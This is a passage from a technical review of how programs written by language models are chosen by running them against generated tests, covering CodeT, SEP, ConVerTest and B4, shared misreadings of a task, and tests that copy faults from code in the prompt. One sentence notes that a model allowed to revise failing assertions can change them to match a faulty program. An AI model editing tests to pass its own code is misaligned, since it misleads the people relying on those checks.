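| `remove_vowels` | 31 programs, 170 tests | 41 programs, 147 tests | 947 | 941 |
| `sort_array` | 3 programs, 158 tests | 4 programs, 138 tests | 274 | 276 |
| `prime_length` | 9 programs, 222 tests | 20 programs, 205 tests | 666 | 917 |
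| `minSubArraySum` | 7 programs, 96 tests | 16 programs, 102 tests | 254 | 408 |

The task in `below_zero` is to detect whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. The wrong programs only check whether there was a withdrawal, yet they pass more tests than the correct ones, so counting passes would have chosen them. The correct group won because it had 79 programs and the wrong group had six. In `remove_vowels`, the wrong programs fail to remove capital vowels. CodeT chose the correct group only because its score uses a square root. Without it, the product of group size and tests passed is 5,270 for the correct programs and 6,027 for the wrong ones.

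The vote on `sort_array` was between programs that add the first and last elements, which are correct, and programs that sum the whole list. The wrong group won with four programs to three, although the correct programs passed 20 more tests. Both groups probably passed many of the same tests, since the two readings often give the same output. One more correct program would have reversed the result under either version of the score. Only seven of the 100 programs belonged to these two groups, so chance played a large part in the result.

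The other two failures were clearer. The wrong `prime_length` programs treat 1 as a prime number, so they fail only on strings of length one. Few generated tests will use such a string, so the wrong programs can pass nearly as many tests as the correct ones. `minSubArraySum` asks for the smallest sum of any unbroken stretch of a list. The wrong programs start a new stretch whenever the running total becomes negative, which is the right rule for finding the largest sum, a much more familiar exercise. The wrong group had more programs and more tests than the correct one. Chen and colleagues describe this as the most common kind of failure, in which the model misunderstands the problem and then writes both programs and tests based on that misunderstanding.

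### Comparisons from 2026

Later work has tried to improve both the scoring and the grouping. Because grouped programs must pass exactly the same tests, one different result among 400 separates two programs. With code-cushman-001, the 100 programs for a HumanEval problem split into 27 consensus sets on average, and the top-ranked set had about ten programs. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) interprets CodeT's score as the geometric mean of two estimates of how consistent a program is with the model's other output, one based on programs and one on tests. Its "soft" version replaces the all-or-nothing count of matching programs with a smoother estimate and consistently does better than the original.

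*Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) forms the groups without generated tests. Its method, SEP, first discards programs that fail the public examples in the problem statement. It then compares the remaining programs using symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and works out the conditions that lead to each path through the code. A solver searches for a separating input, one that gives two programs different outputs, although the programs may differ because of a mistake in one of them rather than different readings of the problem. SEP puts the two programs in different groups if the solver finds such an input, and treats them as equivalent if it finds none within a time limit. Finally, SEP returns a program from the largest group.

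One of their problems asks for the largest product of any selection of numbers from a list. All ten candidate programs passed the public examples. The solver then found the list [0, 0, −1], for which one program returned 0 and another returned 1, and it separated two more programs in the same way. The largest group of programs that still agreed had seven members, all correct.

Cho and colleagues tested seven models with between 4 and 20 billion parameters on HumanEval+, which adds many more tests to HumanEval, and on 438 LiveCodeBench problems. Each model wrote ten programs per problem. The figures below are average percentages of problems solved:

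| Method | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One program, no selection | 75.4 | 56.5 |
| The model reads the ten programs and picks one | 76.1 | 56.9 |
| CodeT | 79.3 | 61.1 |
| SEP without the public examples | 78.1 | 60.7 |
| SEP | 82.6 | 64.7 |
| At least one of ten programs correct | 87.3 | 70.4 |

CodeT still helps these newer models, and much more than asking the model to choose a program by reading the candidates. But it raises scores by only about four or five points, compared with 18.8 for code-davinci-002. There is less to gain because the newer models are right more often at the first attempt and wrote ten programs instead of 100. For Qwen3-14B on LiveCodeBench, CodeT raised the score only from 83.0% to 83.2%.

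SEP's advantage over CodeT comes from the public examples. Without them, it scored slightly below CodeT on both benchmarks. CodeT ran on all ten programs in this comparison, unfiltered, so the table does not show which method would be better if both could use the examples. The solver's search for separating inputs seems roughly as useful as a few hundred generated tests, and it needs less computing. For HumanEval+, SEP averaged 21 minutes per model on a desktop processor, while writing CodeT's tests alone took about three hours on a much more powerful graphics processor, though two of the seven models account for most of that time.

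Cho and colleagues acknowledge that even when programs are compared precisely, those based on the same confident misinterpretation will form one group, which may be the largest. They counted how often most of the programs in the largest group were wrong even though at least two of the ten candidates were correct. On HumanEval+, this happened in 64 of 970 cases without the public examples and in 35 with them. On LiveCodeBench, the examples reduced the number from 151 to 78.

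### Using agreement to filter the tests

The same vote can also identify bad tests. *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) presents ConVerTest, a method for building a reliable set of tests for a function that nobody has written yet. ConVerTest first prompts the model for test scenarios with inputs but no expected outputs. The model completes each scenario several times, and ConVerTest keeps the most common completion. The model also writes candidate programs, generates questions about possible faults in each, and revises the programs. ConVerTest runs every program on every test and ranks the groups with CodeT's score, including the square root. It then takes a program from the top group as the reference and keeps only the tests that this program passes.

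Taherkhani and colleagues used the benchmarks' own solutions to check which tests were valid. The table gives the percentage of valid tests before and after the filter, for BigCodeBench-Hard, whose problems involve many software libraries, and LBPP, a set of 161 Python problems written to be harder than HumanEval's:

| Model | BigCodeBench-Hard, before | After | LBPP, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
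| GPT-5 mini | 72 | 86 | 77 | 84 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 76 | 91 | 73 | 88 |
| Gemma 12B | 51 | 90 | 53 | 84 |

The filter kept between 89% and 96% of the valid tests and reduced line coverage by at most two percentage points. The agreement vote seems to account for most of the improvement in validity. When Qwen3-Coder wrote its LBPP tests and programs in a single step each, without repeated completions or self-questioning, the filter raised the share of valid tests from 54% to 89%. The extra steps mainly helped the tests cover more code. With GPT-5 mini on LBPP, for example, the final tests covered 91% of the lines with these steps and 65% without them.

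The filter keeps only tests whose expected output matches what the reference program returns. These tests can therefore find faults in a different program, such as one a developer writes later, but not in the reference itself. If the reference is based on a misreading, ConVerTest discards the correct tests and keeps the wrong ones on inputs where the correct reading and the misreading give different outputs. With the `sort_array` votes from CodeT, it would have kept the 138 tests that the whole-list programs pass.

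Many of the invalid tests came from misreading the specification. In a sample of 100, Taherkhani and colleagues found 28 that expected behaviour the specification did not require, 15 that were wrong about the function's logic, and 12 that were wrong about an edge case. Another 12 resulted from an ambiguous or incomplete docstring, and 19 misused a library function. The rest broke the stated limits on the input or expected the wrong output format. They argue that the vote is well suited to catching invented requirements, because a program that follows the docstring closely will probably fail such a test. This is reasonable unless the model's programs implement the same invented requirement.

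## When agreement is evidence of correctness

The same voting rule picked correct programs for `below_zero` and wrong ones for `minSubArraySum`. In *B4*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024) tried to explain such differences. They modelled how a matrix of passes and failures might arise, then asked which programs are most likely to be correct given only that matrix. Their selection rule, also called B4, assumes that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests. This assumption fails when the programs and tests share a misreading of the problem, because wrong programs then routinely pass wrong tests.

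### A probability model of the passing matrix

Suppose a language model has written *N* programs and *M* tests for one problem. Each program is correct with probability θₓ. Each test is correct, meaning that its expected output is right, with probability θᵧ. A correct program passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one. A wrong program passes a correct test with probability θ₁ and an incorrect test with probability θ₀:

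| Chance of a pass | Correct test | Incorrect test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong program | θ₁ | θ₀ |

There are also two independence assumptions: the language model samples the programs and tests independently, and a program's chance of passing a test depends only on whether the program and the test are each correct.

Let *X* be a guess at which programs are correct, *Y* a guess at which tests are correct, and *E* the passing matrix. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior, the probability of the guess after seeing the matrix:

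P(*X*, *Y* | *E*) ∝ P(*E* | *X*, *Y*) · P(*X*, *Y*).

The first factor on the right is the chance of getting this matrix if the guess is true. The second is how plausible the guess was before anyone ran the code. With 100 programs and 100 tests there are 2²⁰⁰ guesses, far too many to try. But since correct programs pass exactly the correct tests, any guess that fits the matrix must take all its correct programs from a single consensus set. B4 therefore goes through the consensus sets and supposes each time that everything in the set is correct and everything outside it is wrong. It then needs four counts:

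- *n*ₓ, the number of programs in the set;
- *n*ᵧ, the number of tests in the set;
- *n*₁, how often programs outside the set pass tests in the set, out of *C*₁ program–test pairs;
- *n*₀, how often programs outside the set pass tests outside the set, out of *C*₀ pairs.

The score is a product of four Beta functions, which gave the method its name:

B(*n*₁ + 1, *C*₁ − *n*₁ + 1) · B(*n*₀ + 1, *C*₀ − *n*₀ + β₀) · B(*n*ₓ + α, *N* − *n*ₓ + 1) · B(*n*ᵧ + α, *M* − *n*ᵧ + 1).

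The Beta function B(*a*, *b*) is the integral of *t*^(*a*−1) · (1 − *t*)^(*b*−1) for *t* from 0 to 1. The four probabilities are not known in advance, so each factor averages over the possible values of one of them, giving more weight to values that are more likely under B4's prior. A large α favours large sets, much as CodeT does, and a large β₀ reflects a prior belief that θ₀ is close to zero.

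In the earlier example with four programs for *a* + *b*, the two adding programs pass three tests. The other two programs pass those tests in three of six cases and the remaining tests in three of four. With α and β₀ both set to 10, the adding set scores 1.20 × 10⁻¹², about ten times the multiplying program's score. The factor for θ₀ is higher for the multiplying program, because it passes both wrong tests, but the other factors outweigh this.

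### Why wrong programs must rarely pass wrong tests

The effect of θ₀ is easier to see for a single test. The likelihood ratio of a pass is the chance that a correct program passes, divided by the chance that a wrong one does:

θᵧ / (θᵧθ₁ + (1 − θᵧ)θ₀).

If θ₀ is zero, this simplifies to 1/θ₁, which does not depend on the share of correct tests. No test is toxic in this case, because every program fails every incorrect test.

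Suppose that 90% of the tests are correct and that a wrong program passes 40% of the correct tests and 2% of the incorrect ones. A correct program passes a random test with probability 0.9, and a wrong program with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.362. A correct program is therefore about 2.5 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. If the tests are independent, these factors multiply, and ten passes favour correctness by about 9,000 to one.

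With a higher θ₀, poor tests can be misleading. If only 30% of the tests are correct and θ₁ is still 0.4, passing a test is evidence that a program is wrong when θ₀ exceeds about 0.26.

Chen, Hong and colleagues expected θ₀ to be small because a wrong program passes a wrong test only if it matches the test's exact flaw. They checked this on HumanEval with five language models. On most problems θ₀ was close to zero, while θ₁ was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. However, their simulations use θ₀ = 0.1, based on measurements of the CodeGen model. If 0.1 is an average, wrong programs must pass wrong tests quite often on the problems where θ₀ is not near zero.

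Because θ₀ is expected to be low, B4 penalizes a large *n*₀. When it scores a wrong set as if it were correct, it has to treat the correct tests outside that set as incorrect. The correct programs pass those tests, so *n*₀ becomes large. When it scores the right set, the tests outside it really are wrong and few programs pass them, so *n*₀ stays small. With 5,000 pairs and β₀ set to a million, the first pass counted in *n*₀ lowers the score by a factor of about a million and the hundredth by a factor of about 10,000.

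The table shows how often each rule chose a correct program, leaving out problems where all or none of the programs were correct. B4's settings here are β₀ = 100,000 and α = 1,000.

| Benchmark and model | Random choice | Most tests passed | Largest group | CodeT | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, CodeGen | 32.5 | 28.6 | 44.8 | 51.5 | 58.0 |
| HumanEval, Codex | 39.2 | 57.8 | 55.0 | 71.7 | 73.1 |
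| HumanEval, DeepSeek-Coder | 65.3 | 58.2 | 80.4 | 79.2 | 78.5 |
| MBPP, Codex | 55.1 | 70.5 | 71.9 | 80.0 | 81.3 |
| APPS introductory, Codex | 36.2 | 46.4 | 41.6 | 59.5 | 63.7 |
| APPS competition, Codex | 7.9 | 16.8 | 3.1 | 17.3 | 25.2 |

B4 helped most on hard problems. For the competition problems where fewer than half of the programs were correct, it raised the success rate from CodeT's 16.0% to 24.0%. On easier problems, the gain was usually a percentage point or two, and with DeepSeek-Coder on HumanEval, B4 did slightly worse than CodeT.

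### What happens as the numbers grow

The same model of the matrix also shows when the simpler rules fail. Counting passes is reliable if there are enough correct tests, because a wrong program becomes less likely to pass as many tests as a correct one as more correct tests are added. But if the number of tests is fixed and the number of wrong programs grows, the rule's accuracy falls exponentially towards zero, because each additional wrong program might get a high count by luck.

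For example, suppose nine of 30 tests are correct, and a wrong program passes each correct test with probability θ₁ = 0.4 and each incorrect test with probability θ₀ = 0.1. A correct program passes nine tests. A wrong program passes 5.7 on average, but has about a 9% chance of passing nine or more. With eight wrong programs, the chance that none of them ties with or beats the correct program is about 49%. With 80 wrong programs, it is below 0.1%.

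CodeT behaves differently because a lucky program is usually alone in its group. Consider one particular pattern of passes and failures that a wrong program could show. The pattern includes passes on *a* correct and *c* incorrect tests, and failures on *b* correct and *d* incorrect tests. The share of all programs that are wrong and have exactly this pattern is

θ′ = (1 − θₓ) · θ₁ᵃ · (1 − θ₁)ᵇ · θ₀ᶜ · (1 − θ₀)ᵈ.

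Write *n*(wrong) for the number of tests that this wrong set passes, *a* + *c*, and *n*(correct) for the number of correct tests. For a fixed set of tests and a growing number of programs, Chen, Hong and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on which of two products is larger:

- if θ′ · *n*(wrong) < θₓ · *n*(correct), the chance that CodeT ranks the wrong set above the correct one goes to 0;
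- if θ′ · *n*(wrong) > θₓ · *n*(correct), that chance goes to 1.

The products are CodeT's scores for the two groups in the long run, since θ′ and θₓ are the shares of programs in those groups. For the multiplying program in the *a* + *b* example, with θ₁ and θ₀ as before and 20% of programs correct, the products are about 0.003 and 0.6, so the correct set scores far higher. With a few hundred tests, θ′ becomes tiny because a wrong program would have to reproduce the whole pattern by chance. If programs and tests behaved this way, CodeT would go wrong in the long run only when correct programs were extremely rare.

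CodeT's failures don't fit the assumption that wrong programs err independently. For `minSubArraySum`, 16 wrong programs passed exactly the same 102 tests. Independent errors would almost never produce such a group, but a shared misunderstanding easily could.

Newer experiments suggest that B4 does not always beat counting passes. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, Qwen3-235B wrote ten programs and ten test suites per problem. Choosing the program with the highest average pass rate solved 35.4% of BigCodeBench-Hard and 63.2% of a set of quantum programming problems, while B4 solved 33.2% and 60.6%. On LeetCode problems, both methods solved about 25%. Ten programs may be too few for the weakness of counting passes to matter much.

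### When most programs and tests share a misreading

A language model can write each program and each test in a separate call and still misread the task in 60% of the calls. The assumption that a pass depends only on whether the program and the test are correct then fails, because a pass also depends on which interpretation of the task each one follows.

In a hypothetical example, a model writes 100 programs and 500 tests. The same misreading appears in 60% of the programs and 60% of the tests, and there are no other errors. Half of the tests with the misreading and half of those without it use separating inputs.

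| Tests | Number | 60 misreading programs | 40 correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading, separating input | 150 | pass | fail |
| Misreading, other input | 150 | pass | pass |
| Correct reading, separating input | 100 | fail | pass |
| Correct reading, other input | 100 | pass | pass |
| Tests passed | | 400 | 350 |

CodeT multiplies the number of programs in a group by the number of tests they pass. The group based on the misreading scores 60 × 400 = 24,000, and the correct group scores 40 × 350 = 14,000. Using the square root of the number of programs changes the scores to about 3,100 and 2,200, so the wrong group still scores higher. It also scores higher if only the number of tests passed is counted.

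Of the 500 expected outputs, 350 are correct because the misreading and the correct reading give the same answer on those inputs. But the programs based on the misreading pass all 150 wrong tests, so θ₀ is 1 instead of nearly 0.

All four factors of B4's score favour the misreading group too. The factor for θ₀ makes matters worse because the misreading programs pass wrong tests 9,000 times, which B4 considers very unlikely, whereas the equivalent count is only 4,000 if B4 supposes that the misreading group is correct. Chen, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that θ₀ can rise when language models misinterpret a problem, and suggest a larger β₀ for such cases. That seems to be the wrong direction, because the average value of θ₀ under their prior is 1/(1 + β₀), so a larger β₀ strengthens the belief that θ₀ is near zero. In this example, the factor favours the misreading group by a little over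 two to one when β₀ is 1, and by roughly 10²⁰⁰⁰ to one when β₀ is 10,000.

Sampling more programs makes the error more likely. If the test counts stay at 400 and 350 and each new program has a 60% chance of misreading the task, CodeT chooses wrongly whenever more than 46.7% of the programs contain the misreading. The chance of this is about 83% with ten programs, 99.7% with 100, and practically 100% with 1,000. This is the same convergence as in the theorem, except that the wrong group's share of the programs is 60% instead of a tiny θ′.

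Better tests help CodeT only if they are much better. If 80% of the tests followed the correct reading while 60% of the programs still misread the task, the misreading programs would pass 300 tests and the correct ones 450. CodeT would give both groups the same score, 18,000. Counting only the tests passed would choose a correct program, because it ignores how many programs agree.

The likelihood ratio shows the same loss of evidence. Keep the earlier figure of 0.9 for the chance that a correct program passes. For a program based on a misreading, suppose that 80% of the tests share the misreading and that the program passes all of those. It passes 40% of the others, as before. Its chance of passing a test is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88, and the ratio falls from about 2.5 to

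0.9 / 0.88 ≈ 1.02.

Even if the factors still multiplied, ten passes would now favour correctness by only about 1.25 to one, and reaching the earlier 9,000 to one would take about 400 passes. But the factors would not multiply, because tests that share a misreading largely repeat the same evidence. A failed test is also weaker evidence that the program is wrong, favouring that conclusion by 1.2 to one, compared with about six to one in the independent case.

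*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) compares this situation to common-mode failure in engineering, where two components fail together for the same reason. It adds that a second agent does not help if it inherits the misunderstanding from the first agent's code or notes. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) finds that on some problems, many programs fail in the same way on the same inputs.

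### Why the matrix cannot settle the question

A second problem could have the proportions reversed, with 60% of the programs and tests following the correct reading and 40% sharing a misreading. The passing matrix can be the same for both problems, with 60 programs passing 400 tests and 40 programs passing 350, including 250 tests that every program passes. Any rule that uses only the matrix has to choose the same group both times, so it will be wrong on one of the problems. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the two kinds of problem would produce the same matrix at any size.

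An appendix by Cai (2026), in *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection*, proves that this can happen even if all of B4's independence assumptions hold. One version of the proof has two tests and the following two worlds:

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | both correct | both wrong |
| Correct programs | 96% | about 1% |
| A wrong program's chance of passing each test | 50% | about 99% |
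| Programs that pass both tests | 97% | 97% |
| Programs with each other pattern | 1% | 1% |

In the first world, nearly all the programs that pass both tests are correct. In the second, every program that passes both is wrong, and the correct programs are among the 1% that fail both. For any rule that uses only the matrix, the success rates in the two worlds add up to at most about 99%, so a rule that is nearly always right in one is nearly always wrong in the other. With many programs, the best success rate any rule can guarantee in both worlds is about 49.5%.

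Most people would think the first world more likely, and B4's usual settings favor it too, because the second world needs a θ₀ of about 0.99, which seems implausible. That judgment rests on a belief about how language models make mistakes, and the matrix contains no evidence for it.

Cai mainly asked whether calculating B4's probabilities more exactly would lead to better choices. B4 scores the possibility that every program in a group is correct. But a wrong program can land in a correct group by chance, and an exact calculation adds up all these possibilities to find the probability that a particular program is correct.

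At three default settings, the exact calculation changed none of the choices in 2,421 comparisons on existing data. Cai then fixed the procedure in advance and applied it to 1,345 matrices from CoSPlay, a system that revises programs and tests together. Again, it changed none of the choices in 4,035 comparisons at the default settings. Across 80 different settings, it changed 85 choices in 107,600 comparisons. Four of those changes improved the expected success rate, five reduced it, and 76 made no difference.

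In one of the changed cases, a single program passed all 15 generated tests, while 12 programs passed only the first. B4 chose the single program, and the exact calculation chose one of the 12. All 16 candidate programs failed at least one of the benchmark's tests, so neither choice was correct. In 774 of the 1,345 matrices, no candidate passed all the available benchmark tests, so no selection rule could have succeeded.

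The data also cast some doubt on B4's assumption that all correct programs pass the same tests. In 156 matrices, at least two programs passed the benchmark tests but had different results on the generated ones. However, each problem had at most eight benchmark tests, so some of these programs may have been wrong. Better choices seem to require better tests or better assumptions, since the arithmetic is already good enough.

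### The limit set by an ambiguous description

Running more tests cannot make an ambiguous task description clear. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* states this limit as a mathematical bound for a model that improves its work over several rounds. In each round the model writes a program and a test suite, an interpreter runs them, and the model receives a summary of the results before trying again.

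The analysis divides the value of an attempt into an observable part, how well the program does on the model's own tests, and a hidden part, the correction needed to get from that score to true correctness. Regret is the difference between the best possible result and the actual one. Over *T* rounds, the expected total regret is at most

*c* · √(*T*Γ) + *T*Δ,

where *c* is a constant, Γ measures the uncertainty about the observable results, and Δ is the irreducible regret. If Γ stops growing, dividing by *T* gives an average of *c* · √(Γ/*T*) + Δ per round. The first term shrinks as the model learns how the language and its libraries behave. The second stays the same in every round.

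The bound depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the language model chooses each attempt with the probability that the attempt is the best one, given the results so far. The paper calls this a stylized description, not a guarantee. The proof also assumes that the two parts of the value, the observable score and the hidden part, are independent, which is hard to reconcile with defining the hidden part as true correctness minus the observable score.

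The experiments estimate Δ by comparing ten rounds of feedback from the model's own tests with ten rounds of feedback from the benchmark's tests. These are the results for Qwen3-235B, in percent of problems solved:

| Benchmark | First round | Ten rounds, own tests | Ten rounds, benchmark's tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 33.4 | 33.1 | 63.8 | 30.7 |
| Quantum programming (QiskitHumanEvalSim) | 53.0 | 56.2 | 72.3 | 16.1 |
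| LeetCode | 24.7 | 72.1 | 72.1 | about 0 |

The LeetCode descriptions usually include example inputs and outputs, so they are harder to misread. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues, a similar comparison with the MiniMax M2.7 model gave a gap of 5.3 points. When Gemini 3 Pro added explanations of the tests, with examples, to the quantum programming descriptions, the improvement over ten rounds rose from 3.2 to 7.1 points.

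The gap does not come from ambiguity alone, however. GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1 gained almost nothing from their own tests, even on the LeetCode problems, whose descriptions were as clear for them as for Qwen3. The paper attributes this to their poor tests. Feedback from the benchmark's tests also gives the model information about the checks that decide its score, which could widen the gap a little.

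The paper also gives the positive predictive value of Qwen3's test suites, which normally means the share of passing programs that are correct. In the first round it was 41% on BigCodeBench-Hard, 73% on the quantum problems and 74% on LeetCode. Compared with the success rates in the first column, passing the whole suite favoured correctness by roughly 1.4, 2.4 and 9 to one. If the term has its usual meaning here, the model's tests were good evidence of correctness on LeetCode and very weak evidence on BigCodeBench-Hard.

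In practice nobody has the benchmark's tests, so the paper proposes estimating Δ from how often the model's successive programs behave differently. The estimates were 27.1% for BigCodeBench-Hard and 11.7% for the quantum problems, fairly close to the measured gaps but lower in both cases. A shared misreading would produce such an underestimate, because programs based on the same wrong interpretation tend to behave alike.

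### When the correct reading is the most common

The usual argument for treating agreement as evidence of correctness is the one used for AlphaCode's clusters, that correct programs behave alike and wrong ones differ. *UCoder* (2025), a method for training code models without reference solutions, therefore treats the largest group of programs that behave alike as probably correct. The argument is reasonable for accidental mistakes, which vary from program to program.

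Misreadings are less varied, since an ambiguous sentence often has only two or three natural interpretations. Agreement can still work if the correct interpretation is the most common. With the 60/40 proportions reversed, CodeT would choose a correct program about 99.7% of the time with 100 programs, although only 60% of the programs were correct. Voting amplifies whatever the model does most often, even if that is a mistake, so it removes only the mistakes the model makes occasionally.

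In the B4 experiments on APPS, choosing from the largest group was better than choosing at random on the introductory problems, with 41.6% correct compared with 36.2%. On the competition problems it was worse, with 3.1% correct compared with 7.9%. Agreement is therefore least reliable on hard problems, where a developer would most want a second opinion.

One possible safeguard is to accept an answer only if at least half of the programs agree on it. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) describes this rule as ineffective when a model's errors are correlated. It raises the same objection to generated specifications, because one incomplete specification can accept many wrong programs. The rule helps when the programs are split into many small groups, since it then gives no answer, but it would accept the misreading in the 60/40 example.

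Another option is to give some programs more weight than others. In an example from *ExeCRE* (2026), two kinds of bug affect the same input, so four wrong programs return the same output and win a majority vote. *ExeCRE* instead uses a Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method for combining unreliable judges, to estimate each program's error rate from the programs' agreements across all inputs. This can work when programs that agree on one input disagree on others, which is evidence that they are unreliable. Programs with a shared misreading agree on every input, so the method would have little basis for giving them less weight.

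Disagreement is more dependable evidence than agreement. If two programs return different outputs for an input that has only one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong, even if the model misunderstood the task. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi et al., 2025) uses this to calculate a lower bound on the probability that a program is wrong. On the average task, its method identified about two-thirds of the incorrect programs without false alarms. The estimate is only a lower bound because programs that make the same mistake do not disagree, and the missed third probably includes many of these.

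## Tests written after seeing the code

CodeT generates programs and tests in separate calls to the model, so the prompt for a test never includes a program. Many developers instead ask a model for a function and then, in the same conversation, for tests of it, or they use a tool that sends the existing code along with the request. The program is then part of the model's context, the text the model has received or written so far. A language model writes its answer one small piece at a time, and everything in the context affects which piece is likely to come next. If the program contains a mistake, the expected outputs in the tests may therefore repeat it.

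Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, give an example from a Java library. The method `StringUtils.equals` should compare two pieces of text by their characters, whether each is stored in a `String` or a `StringBuilder`. A faulty version returns false when it compares a `String` with a `StringBuilder`, even if both contain "abc". A model given this version wrote a test asserting that the two are not equal. The test passes on the faulty code and will fail once someone repairs it. It has the same effect as a test that records the code's output, although the model got the value by reading the code instead of running it.

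### Fault detection with and without the code

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measures how much a faulty program in the context weakens the tests a model writes, using five models and tasks from HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench.

Each model wrote ten programs per task. The researchers ran these on the benchmark's tests and kept the ones that returned a wrong output without crashing. They also removed every program that failed more than half of the tests, and for each task they chose the remaining program that failed the fewest. The faults in the final sample therefore tend to affect few inputs, like those in the wrong `prime_length` programs from the CodeT study, which fail only on strings of length one.

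The models then wrote tests in a fresh session, given the task description, the faulty program, or both. They could revise a test only to fix compilation errors. This restriction matters because a model that may also revise failing assertions can change them to match the program.

A suite detected a fault if one of its tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution. Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, while tests written after seeing the faulty code detected about 14%. Adding the program to the description lowered detection by 13.2 percentage points on average, and replacing the description with the program lowered it by 15.1. The difference between these two conditions was not statistically significant for any model, so the description had little effect once the program was in the prompt.

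Konstantinou and colleagues also tried three prompting methods that might make a model think harder about the task:

- Summarising asks the model to describe the code in words before it writes the tests.
- Chain-of-thought asks it to reason about the expected behaviour first.
- Chain-of-verification asks it to write the tests, answer questions meant to expose mistakes, and then correct them.

A further experiment imitated an ordinary coding session. The model first received the request for a program, and the researchers inserted the chosen faulty program as its reply. The request for tests came next in the same conversation. The table shows how many percentage points each method fell below tests written from the description alone:

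| Model | Description and code | Summarising | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-verification | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 |
| Average | 13.2 | 15.5 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.7 |

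The paper's text gives averages of 13.4 for chain-of-thought and 11.7 for the conversation, which do not match its figures for the individual models. Every difference in the table is statistically significant. GPT-5 mini lost about as much with its built-in reasoning as DeepSeek-V4-Flash did without built-in reasoning.

Neither the number of tests nor line coverage explains the result. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with chain-of-verification and 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set detected fewer faults. GPT-5 mini's smallest suites were the ones it wrote from the description, and they were also its best. On average, the suites covered between 95% and 99% of the lines whether or not the model saw the code along with the description.

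The advantage also held with poorer descriptions. On MBPP, tests written from deliberately vague or incomplete descriptions detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written from the full description and the code. This may be partly because MBPP problems are short and well known, so a model can often guess the rest of the task from a few words.

### Why the tests missed more faults

The paper separates detecting a fault from triggering it. A test triggers a fault if the faulty program and the reference solution give different outputs for the values it checks, whatever the test itself expects. Suppose the faulty program is `sort_by_total` and the input is [2, 4, 3, 0, 1, 5, 6]. The faulty program returns the ascending list and the reference solution the descending one, so the input triggers the fault. Whether the test detects it depends on the assertion:

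| The test expects | Faulty program | Reference solution |
|---|---|---|
| the descending list | fails | passes |
| the ascending list | passes | fails |
| some other list | fails | fails |
| any list of seven numbers | passes | passes |

Only a test that expects the descending list detects the fault. The faulty program returns the ascending list, so it passes a test that expects that list.

Tests written from the description alone had the highest detection rates but often the lowest triggering rates. Models that saw the code were therefore usually at least as good at choosing inputs that expose the fault, so they must have missed more faults because of poor assertions. This is good evidence that the expected outputs got worse, but weaker evidence of copying, because a miscalculated value or a loose assertion also leaves a triggered fault undetected. Konstantinou and colleagues did not directly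 measure whether the assertions were correct, and they present poor assertions only as a likely explanation.

The sample also limits the conclusions. Every program in it is faulty, so the experiment cannot measure how often the tests would reject correct programs. A method that detects more faults could also reject more correct code. The researchers also removed the obvious faults, for which the gap might be larger or smaller.

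Even the better-performing tests, written without seeing the code, missed three out of four faults, partly because the faults chosen were hard. But *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that generated suites detected at most about 30% of faults even when the models received fault-triggering inputs and an explicit specification, so finding the right input is evidently not the only difficulty. Hiding the code also cannot prevent a model from making the same mistake in both the code and the tests.

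The 25% figure may even overstate how useful the suites would be in practice. A suite counts if it has one good test, even if its other tests fail on the reference solution. A developer has no reference solution, so they would have to work out which failures came from bugs in the code and which from incorrect tests.

### More direct evidence of copying

Zhao and colleagues directly counted how often model-written tests copied the behaviour of faulty code. They had 11 models write tests for 318 Java methods with real faults from open-source projects, each with a faulty and a repaired version. They call a test misguided if it passes on the faulty version and fails on the repaired one. Models given the faulty version wrote significantly more misguided tests, and fewer tests that found the fault, than models given the repaired version.

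Counting the tests that pass on faulty code, as an earlier study did, is not enough, because most of those tests also pass on the repaired version. The two versions behave alike on most inputs. Zhao and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to different tests. When the prompt included the faulty code, these probabilities shifted towards tests that assert the faulty behaviour.

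Their remedy is to have a model write a docstring from the code, then give the test writer the docstring instead of the code. This produced fewer misguided tests and found more faults. It had little effect if the code stayed in the prompt with the docstring, which probably explains why summarising did not help in the experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues. The docstring can still repeat the fault, since the model has only the faulty method and the surrounding class to work from. A method name like `equals` may be enough to reveal the intention, but a name would not help with an unusual rule that appears only in the requirements.

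An earlier experiment looked at how models judge assertions that somebody else wrote. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, gave models Java code, a test and an assertion, and asked whether the assertion was correct. Some of the code contained a small artificial fault. The table shows the percentage of correct assertions that each model accepted when it saw the whole class and its documentation:

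| Model | Correct code | Faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.3 | 37.2 |
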